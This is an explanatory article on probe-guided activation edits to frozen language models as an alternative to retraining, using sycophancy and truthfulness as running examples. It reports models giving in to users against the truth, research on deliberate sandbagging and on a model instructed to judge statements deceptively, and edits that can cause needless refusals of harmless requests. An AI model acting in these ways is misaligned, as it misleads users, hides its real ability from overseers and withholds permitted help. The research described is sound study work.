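# Probe-guided edits to a frozen language model as a substitute for retraining

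## What a probe reads, what an edit changes and what retraining changes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on the text so far and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers who want different behaviour usually retrain the model. They supply new examples or reward better answers, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. Another approach leaves the weights frozen and edits the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs. To choose the edit, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in those numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a trained probe to steer a language model. Researchers still disagree about how far such edits can replace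 retraining.

### Activations and the residual stream

For every token the model starts with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens; the other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at its own position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that the vector h after layer ℓ is

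h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Researchers also record activations inside a layer, such as the output of a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in the attention part. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

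The additive design makes editing practical. If an experimenter adds a vector to the stream at layer 15, every later layer receives it as if a component of the model had added it.

Most edits also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations, and the dot product v·h (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

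### From labelled texts to a probe

Sycophancy, a model's readiness to agree with its user at the expense of truth, is a convenient example. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks whether the T-Rex was nearer in time to the Stegosaurus or to us, and the model correctly answers that it was nearer to us. The user politely doubts this without giving an argument, and the model apologises and switches to the wrong answer.

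Building a probe for sycophancy requires examples of a model giving in to a user and of the same model holding firm. To get them, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 openings in which a user makes a false claim and an assistant corrects it. They added one of ten stock phrases of pushback to each opening and let the model under study, such as Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, write the next reply. GPT-5 then labelled each conversation as sycophantic, not sycophantic or neither. On a sample of 100 conversations from all their datasets, a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels. The researchers trimmed the set so that both classes had the same average length, because a probe might otherwise learn to detect long replies. This left 500 conversations of each kind, which they ran through the model, saving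 the last token's residual-stream activation at every layer.

The probe itself is logistic regression. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the model gave in. Training adjusts the weight vector w and the constant b until p is high on the sycophantic examples and low on the others. The language model does not change at all during this.

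A probe should be tested on texts it was not trained on. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a text. Baez and colleagues report 0.98 for Gemma and 0.91 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

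Those scores are high, but they come from the end of the conversation, after the model has written its capitulation, where a probe can score well by detecting what the reply says. An edit has to act earlier, while the model is still writing the reply. Even a perfect score would show only that the activations contain the information, and later layers may never use it.

### Where the direction comes from

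An edit needs a direction v. The probe's weight vector w provides one, pointing from the "held firm" side of the boundary to the "gave in" side.

A simpler recipe skips the classifier. Take the average activation over the sycophantic examples and subtract the average over the rest:

v = mean(h, gave in) − mean(h, held firm).

The difference of means is the mean activation of one class minus that of the other. It requires no fitting and can work from very little data. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes its smallest version, Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a single contrasting prompt. The difference of means may point in a quite different direction from the classifier's weight vector w, because the classifier is fitted to whatever best separates the classes, while the means include everything that differs between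 them.

One can also learn v by gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model itself. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that adds v to the activation at every token and adjusts v to make a set of desired responses as probable as possible. In the running example, those would be replies that politely stand by the correct answer. The objective is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, but all the model's weights stay frozen and only the few thousand entries of v change.

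The remaining common source is a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels to train. It is a two-layer network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each dictionary entry i, fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second, the decoder, reconstructs the activation as a constant plus the sum of fᵢ(h)·dᵢ over all entries. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength, and the second penalty keeps most entries at zero. Each entry, with its direction dᵢ, is called a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for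 at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The team identified several features for sycophancy.

### Three kinds of edit

The vector v has three standard uses. Here v has length 1, so v·h is the amount of h that lies along v.

Addition, or steering, is the most common edit. It replaces h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes h towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. Researchers find α by trial and error, since too small a value does nothing and too large a value ruins the text. Activation sizes differ between models and layers, so *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models keep or lose their default persona, sets the strength relative to the average length of the activations at the chosen layer.

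Projection replaces h with h − (v·h)v. It removes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest alone. There is no strength to choose.

Clamping sets the amount along v to a chosen value c, by replacing h with h + (c − v·h)v. Projection is the case where c is zero. A clamp can also work on one side only, as a floor or a ceiling. *The Assistant Axis* uses a floor:

h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0).

The formula raises the amount along v to the threshold τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing because the minimum is zero. To choose τ, the researchers measured v·h over 912,000 responses, some in the model's normal voice and some in character, and took the 25th percentile. They had to clamp several neighbouring layers at once to see a useful effect, eight in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers clamp the strength of a feature instead. United Nations University's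 *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* describes the exaggerated behaviour that results when researchers hold a sycophantic-praise feature far above its normal level.

Suppose the direction v represents giving in, and two tokens' activations have components of 6 and 1 along it. Addition with α = −4 changes these to 2 and −3, so the second token, which needed little correction, ends up at a value the model may rarely produce. Projection sets both to 0. A ceiling of 2 lowers the first to 2 and leaves the second at 1.

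### The edit at work

Baez and colleagues steered Llama with a difference-of-means vector. They tried the layers in the middle third of the model and kept the one where steering had the most effect. Varying α changed the rate at which the model gave in by 22 percentage points on factual questions, and by 59 points on opinion questions with a vector built from opinion conversations.

Genadi and colleagues used probe weights instead, on the smaller Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured the share of initially correct answers that turned wrong after the user expressed doubt. They edited either the residual stream, the MLP outputs or a selection of attention heads, choosing the heads with the most accurate probes, as in the earlier method Inference-Time Intervention. For comparison, they also tried a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model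 to stay truthful, and a random-direction control, which makes the same kind of edit along a random vector to show the effect of an arbitrary edit.

| Correct answers that turned wrong | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
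| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The residual-stream probe on Gemma was 99.6% accurate at its best layer, but pushing along the residual-stream direction did not lower the rate. The same procedure did lower the rate when applied to the attention heads, halving it on Llama. The residual-stream edit on Llama lowered the rate from 51.7% to 44.2%, but this is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the control, a random push in the heads, lowered it slightly more.

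### What retraining and prompting change instead

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also updates the weights, but towards answers that score well with a reward model trained on people's preferences. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes full fine-tuning as reliable on its target task but expensive, dependent on large amounts of data and prone to damaging other abilities.

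LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common variant of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The model then uses W + BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner width (the rank) of 8 adjusts 65,536. A steering vector for a model of that width has 4,096 entries in total, whereas the other two counts are for a single matrix.

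Prompting changes neither weights nor activations directly. It changes the input, and the activations follow.

| Method | What it alters | Access it needs | Data and computation | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Ability to send text | An instruction, perhaps some examples; no training | Delete the prompt |
| Edit | Activations during the run | Ability to read and write activations | One pair of prompts to some hundreds of labelled texts; little or no training | Switch it off |
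| LoRA | A small correction to the weights | The weights, or a developer's tuning service | Example responses; gradient training | Remove the correction |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | As for LoRA | Usually the most data and computation | Restore a saved copy |

The methods' data requirements overlap more than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues gave every trained method the same 144 examples per concept, and the fine-tuning methods used only the half that displayed the concept. The methods differed more in how much computation they needed, and the team had enough computation to run full fine-tuning for only 20 of its 500 concepts.

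An edit can also be equivalent to a weight change. An MLP typically ends by adding a constant vector, its bias. Adding αv at every token after that layer has the same effect as increasing the bias by αv, so a developer could store the edit in the weights. Retraining differs from these edits in how flexibly it can change the model's computation. Steering adds the same vector whatever the text. Projection and clamping depend on the text, but only through the single number v·h. Retraining can alter how thousands of numbers combine at every layer, so it can produce a different adjustment for each situation.

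Retraining might have an advantage over a fixed edit in reducing how often a model gives in to users. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma on 817 factual questions, it abandoned a correct answer 21% of the time and replaced a wrong answer with a correct one 11% of the time. Good retraining would reduce the first kind of change and preserve the second, whereas a fixed push against agreement might well reduce both.

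For an edit to replace retraining, the edited model would have to make that distinction about as well as a model fine-tuned for the purpose, on questions unlike those that produced v, and without getting worse at other tasks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the concepts a model represents from those it relies on. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. Similarly, a well-trained assistant could represent its user's displeasure without treating it as evidence. A stricter standard would require an edit to stop the model from relying on that displeasure, but producing the right answer may be enough.

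## The case for editing a frozen model instead of retraining it

The argument for editing starts with cases where a model gives a wrong answer even though its activations contain the information for a right one. Retraining seems like an indirect way to fix such mistakes. A small edit in the right place might get the model to use that information, with far less compute.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed the method that later studies still use as a standard comparison. They tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Asked what happens if you walk under a ladder, the model replied that you will have bad luck. Yet the best probes on its activations distinguished true answers from false ones more than 80% of the time. The team reported a gap of 40 percentage points between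 the probes' accuracy and the model's own. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they only had to classify finished answers as true or false, where guessing gets half right, while the model had to write an answer itself.

### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) edits the outputs of selected attention heads. The procedure has six steps:

1. Join each question to each of its reference answers, true and false. TruthfulQA yields 5,918 such pairs.
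2. Run the pairs through the frozen model and save every head's output x at the last token.
3. Train one probe per head, p = sigmoid(θ·x), on four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Rank the heads by that accuracy and keep the best K.
5. For each of these heads, choose a direction θ of length 1 that points from false to true, and compute σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
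6. While the model writes an answer, replace x with x + ασθ in the chosen heads at every new token.

The factor σ scales the push to each head's normal variation, and α sets the overall strength. After trying combinations on 81 questions, the researchers chose 48 heads and an α of 15. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside the range ordinary text produces. The model still works surprisingly well with it, and even shifts of 20 standard deviations along random directions barely changed its answers.

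Step 5 doesn't specify how to choose the direction θ, and the choice affected the score substantially. TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Unedited LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. With each direction at its best strength, random directions scored 31.2%, the probes' own weight vectors 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. The probes were therefore more useful for choosing heads than for supplying directions. Editing every head instead of a selection scored only 35.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text, and they used the difference of means in their other experiments.

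### The original comparison with fine-tuning

The researchers compared ITI with other methods by giving each method the same 5% of the questions, about 40. Fine-tuning updated all the weights to make true answers more probable and false ones less so. This alone made the model drift, so they alternated it with further training on ordinary web text.

| Method | True × informative | True | Loss on web text | Shift in predictions |
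|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Examples in the prompt, with ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | not reported | not reported |

ITI beat fine-tuning by 7.4 points on the main score. It led by only 2 points on truth alone, so most of its advantage came from giving more informative answers. Putting examples in the prompt worked better than either and required no access to activations.

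The edit disturbed the model more than fine-tuning did on both measures in the last two columns. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and the shift (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.

ITI's best-known result used much more data. The researchers used half of the questions to find heads and directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers did not claim that ITI alone was enough to ensure truthful answers.

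### How the result has held up

Later tests on other models gave mixed results. *REAL* (2025) reports ITI's effect on seven models, measured by the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

| Model | Unedited | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% |
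| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% |

ITI helped the three models that started below 30% and hurt the other four, the two Qwen models badly. Training may have already removed many of these misconceptions from newer models, leaving less for an edit to correct. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that two instruction-tuned models scored 61% and 76% on free-form answers before any edit. ITI lowered the score of one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by two points. But that test had only 100 questions, too few to distinguish a two-point loss from chance, and Sun warns that confirming the explanation would take matched experiments.

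The starting score cannot be the whole explanation, because ITI has had different effects on models that started at similar levels. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), it raised a Llama-3 8B model's score on free-form answers from 46.2% to 53.2% but lowered Gemma-2-2B's score, which began at 48.6%, by about a point. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a larger gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 46.1% to 66.8%, with a variant of ITI that edits every head. The same variant did not improve Gemma-9B-IT, which began at 67.5%. Scores from separate studies are not directly comparable, since they depend heavily on which model marks the answers. When Sun had three models mark the same set of answers, the scores ranged from 39% to 61%.

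*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that a model that sees all of a TruthfulQA question's options at once can often find the right one by avoiding options that paraphrase each other. This does not affect ITI's main results, which use free-form answers. *Judging by the Cover* raises a more relevant concern by showing that a simple classifier can tell the benchmark's true answers from its false ones without seeing the question. The classifier uses only six surface cues, such as whether the answer opens with a negation, how much it hedges and how long it is. A probe trained on those answers might therefore detect a cautious style as well as truth.

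Some of ITI's successes fit that suspicion. Asked what everyone considers the best cuisine, the unedited model chose French, and the edited one replied that no single cuisine is considered the best. But style does not explain everything. Asked whether there is a country where everyone loves anime, the unedited model correctly answered that there is none, while the edited model named Japan, so the edit moved it away from a negation. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes such failures to ITI's uniform strength. Its method uses a probe to set the strength for each answer and to leave correct answers unchanged, and it scores far higher than ITI on TruthfulQA.

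Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) showed that an edit made from a few labelled examples can sometimes beat fine-tuning on the same examples, but not that it does so reliably. The broader case for editing depends on advantages other than higher scores.

### Eight criteria for comparing methods

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a distinct way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and compare the methods on eight criteria. The table gives their ratings for four methods.

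| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | mixed | good | good | good |
| Generalisation: transfer to new settings | mixed | good | good | mixed |
| Specificity: little effect on unrelated behaviour | mixed | poor | mixed | good |
| Compute efficiency | good | poor | good | good |
| Data efficiency | good | poor | mixed | good |
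| Composability: ease of combining changes | good | poor | good | mixed |
| Usability | good | poor | poor | mixed |
| Reversibility | good | poor | good | good |

Steering rates clearly better than full fine-tuning. Compared with LoRA, it rates the same on reliability, computation and reversibility, better on specificity, data and usability, and worse on generalisation and composability. Steering vectors learned by gradient descent generalise better in these ratings than differences of means, but they need more data and computation. The ratings summarise published results, not new experiments, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive".

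### Little data and little computation

An edit can require very little data. ITI's directions stopped improving after relatively few questions, and Activation Addition needs only a single pair of prompts. An edit also adds almost no computation when the model runs. ITI, for example, adds one constant vector per layer.

These figures leave out the search for settings, which requires labelled questions to compare different layers or heads and edit strengths. ITI used 81 questions for this. Even with the search included, the whole process uses far fewer resources than full fine-tuning, though the saving over LoRA is smaller.

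Steering can also work better than retraining with the same amount of data. *Don't Lose Focus* compares LoRA with steering inside the attention heads, using training sets of several sizes. Steering raised the TruthfulQA score more at every size, while LoRA did more damage to other skills as the data grew. The comparison covers only one standard LoRA configuration, so a better-tuned one might do better.

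Recent research on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, supports the cost argument. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made each of three models give wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions, once through a prompt instruction and once through fine-tuning. This gave them six "locked" models whose true ability they knew. Their method, ActFlow, computes a steering direction from a few correct answers and the locked model's activations. It needs no examples of the model answering honestly, and it leaves the weights frozen.

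With 40 correct answers, ActFlow raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85%. LoRA reached 88% with the same answers but trained about 3,000 times as many parameters, and the unlocked models scored 92%. On a second set of questions, which neither method had used, ActFlow reached 68%, LoRA 73% and the unlocked models 79%. The gap between the two methods was much larger on Mistral-7B with the prompt lock, where ActFlow reached 69% and LoRA 88%. These figures are fairly uncertain because each model's result averages only two sets of 40 answers.

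This is about the most favourable setting an edit could have. All six models could answer the questions before the researchers locked them, so the edit only had to release an existing ability. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* expresses doubt that such edits can teach a model a new skill, and describes fine-tuning as more flexible. The cost argument therefore holds only if the model already has the ability. Outside an experiment, a developer may not know whether it does, and a failed edit could mean either that the ability is missing or that the developer found the wrong direction.

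### Reversing and adjusting an edit

An edit is easy to switch off, which is a real advantage over full fine-tuning but hardly one over LoRA, because a developer can also detach a LoRA correction. The remaining advantage is convenience, since a vector of a few thousand numbers is easy to store and to apply only in chosen conversations.

Whether reversibility is desirable depends on the purpose. Ostermann and colleagues recommend steering for temporary or context-dependent changes, and editing the weights for changes that should be global and lasting. A company that releases its model's weights, for instance, cannot make users keep a safety edit switched on.

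The company could write the edit into the weights before release, but later training may then weaken it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, embedded steering in the weights of five models and then gave them further training that was not intended to remove it. Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect of an edit that suppressed refusals, while reinforcement learning from human feedback removed only 2%. The change to the weights survived almost intact in both cases, so the models recovered the old behaviour without reversing the edit. Developers who embed an edit would need to retest it after each round of training.

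Adjustability is the more distinctive benefit. A developer can raise or lower α between answers without retraining, whereas a prompt changes in discrete steps. A developer can also scale a LoRA correction by multiplying BA by a number, so the advantage over LoRA is again a matter of degree.

However, when Li and colleagues increased α, which sets ITI's strength, the main score rose at first and then fell because the model answered "I have no comment" more and more often. They recommend a high setting for users who mainly fear false answers and a lower one for those who also want help. Adjusting α is useful, but it involves a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness, and someone has to measure both at each setting.

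### Leaving other skills intact

Full fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Editing a frozen model leaves its stored weights unchanged, but users interact with the edited model, and its other abilities may suffer while the edit is on.

Li and colleagues originally found that LLaMA-7B improved slightly on three other question sets when they applied their TruthfulQA edit without adjusting it. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. Results were less encouraging when Activation Addition was used to make text less toxic. On material from the message board /pol/, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that the toxicity score fell from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

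*Don't Lose Focus* reports much larger losses. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards four behaviours and averaged its scores on other tasks. On grade-school mathematics, it solved 75.2% of problems unedited, 29.0% after LoRA and 20.6% with ITI. The test was harsh on ITI because the researchers edited all the heads and used whatever strength steered best. Much of the damage from another method was avoidable. That method steers the queries, the vectors with which attention heads select the tokens they draw on. In its plain form, it weakened the model's attention to important parts of the text. The model sometimes said a number was missing when the problem stated it, and it solved only 22.5% of the problems. After the researchers removed the components of the steering vector most responsible for this, the model solved 66.6% and kept nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA.

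The good rating for specificity in the table above depends on the edit's design and strength. Freezing the model guarantees only that any damage stops when the edit is removed.

### An inspectable cause

Fine-tuning spreads its changes over millions of weights, and it is hard to tell from them what the model has learned. An edit acts at a known place and along a known direction, so a developer can at least ask what that direction represents. Tan and colleagues see this as one of the attractions of steering. Their edit to a Qwen model is a single vector of 3,584 numbers, which they can compare with other vectors. The corresponding LoRA correction has 10.1 million numbers and changes every layer.

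Guide Labs, an AI company, built its Steerling-8B model around this idea. The model passes everything it generates through explicit representations of concepts. After a harmful output, a developer can look up which concepts were active and suppress them, or copy in the pattern of concepts that belongs to a refusal. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company claims that such edits cut the rate of harmful outputs from 80% to 29% on a sample of dangerous prompts, without any fine-tuning. It also claims that fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect.

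These figures come from Guide Labs itself. The fine-tuned model was LLaMA-8B rather than Steerling-8B, which weakens the comparison because the result may reflect the model as much as the method. The 29% figure also does not measure how the edits affect harmless requests, and a model given the pattern of a refusal may well refuse those too. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has focused on safety rather than broader capabilities. Steerling-8B also had its concepts built in from the start. A developer with an ordinary model has to find them afterwards, with probes or sparse autoencoders, and can easily mislabel them.

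ActFlow shows that a developer can know exactly which vector restored a model's correct answers without knowing what that vector represents in the model. Tan and colleagues compared their directions with those they obtained from the same models when the models answered honestly. The two were nearly at right angles, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same or opposite directions and random vectors gave 0.01. Yet on three of the locked models, the two directions worked about equally well at the same layer. On two others, ActFlow reached 72% and 82%, while the honest direction never got above 3%.

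## The case that a readable concept need not be one the model uses

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly. Advocates of editing see this gap as an opportunity, but sceptics take it as a warning that the model may not be using the information the probe found. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on a model's final layer picked out the correct answer on 74% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate.

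A probe's accuracy shows that activations contain information about a concept. But the model's behaviour depends on what later layers compute from those activations, which the probe does not measure. Accuracy alone therefore does not guarantee that an edit along the probe's direction will change the behaviour, or that any change will come from the concept the probe was trained to detect.

A probe can mislead because the probe, rather than the model, computes the concept, because it detects information that later layers don't use, or because it detects something that only correlates with the concept. Researchers have tested each possibility.

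### When the probe does the computing

A flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, so a high score may reflect what the classifier learned rather than how the model represents anything. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, using probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Testing on new sentences does not reveal the memorising, because most of the words also appeared in training.

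They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Editing methods that choose layers or heads by probe accuracy, as Inference-Time Intervention does, could therefore select those where words are merely easy to recognise.

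*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label never changes, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's label. Selectivity thus measures only how well a probe resists this kind of memorisation. Most editing methods use linear probes, which are less prone to it but still reach 71% accuracy on random labels.

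### When later layers ignore the information

Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses what it reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from the activations and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. Their model was BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

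1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a probe with a single weight vector, this is the ordinary projection edit.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The repetition is necessary because many directions can carry the same property. Repeated removal can also take out a large part of the activation, so the team compared each result with the removal of an equal number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's final layer, where each activation has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly on an easy version of the task, in which the input includes the word to be predicted.

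| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
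| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the phrase-boundary information did no harm. Removing coarse part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removal caused. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random removal was almost as destructive, so that result is less informative.

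Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the target word and removed information about phrase boundaries from middle layers, BERT's predictions got somewhat worse. A finding that a model does not use a concept therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

Such leftovers are likely, because information stays in the residual stream after its last use unless a later component cancels it. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts images. Linear probes could identify what an image showed from its tokens throughout the model. But setting those tokens' activations to zero after layer 12 left the model's descriptions coherent, apparently because the information had already passed into the text tokens. Coherence is a weak measure, since a fluent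 description can be wrong, but steering the image tokens also had less effect in later layers, which supports the same explanation.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a single probe direction that the model does not use. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively and used a truth probe that works in this setting. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

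Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the team removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading. On statements that the team had not used for the rankings, the gap was smaller, with 12% flipped by removing the shared features and 8.5% by removing the probe-only ones. Features that matter mostly to the probe can therefore still have some influence on the model. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" whatever the facts, so they did not make the model more honest.

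The extent of the mismatch varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used directions for relations between a category and its members. In two Llama models, the directions worked fairly well both for reading the relation and for changing word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but the directions gave little control over the predictions.

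### When the probe reads a correlated concept

Suppose a probe identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that the probe may be recognising individual words, each of which usually belongs to only one category. An edit along the probe's direction would then change information about which word is present instead of its grammatical category.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on such substitutes even when the concept itself is easy to read. In their ideal case, the concept and the model's main task occupy separate dimensions, and the concept's dimensions are enough for perfect accuracy. The probe maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task dimensions also happen to separate those examples, tilting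 the boundary to use the task dimensions widens the margin, so the probe mixes the two sets of dimensions.

A small example shows how a tilted probe can spoil an edit. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for a person's profession and the second for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first. Two people in the same profession have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), so the classifier gives them the same label. An ideal gender probe would point along (0, 1), but a tilted one might point along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out the tilted direction turns the activations into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The first numbers now have opposite signs, so the classifier, which ignored gender before the edit, predicts different professions for two people who differed only in gender.

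Kumar and colleagues checked this by training classifiers on data where the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. Removing the concept should therefore not have changed their accuracy. On a synthetic task, however, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. It did the same on a task about contradictory sentences whenever the concept correlated with the right answer. Stopping early did not solve the problem, and in one synthetic case the classifier depended more on the concept at the usual stopping point than at the start.

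This weakens amnesic probing's positive results, because a drop in performance can come from losing correlated information that the model uses. Removing random directions does not control for that loss. Elazar and colleagues partly controlled for it by giving BERT the removed labels back and training its output layer to use them. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the property.

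### LEACE and the meaning of "linearly erased"

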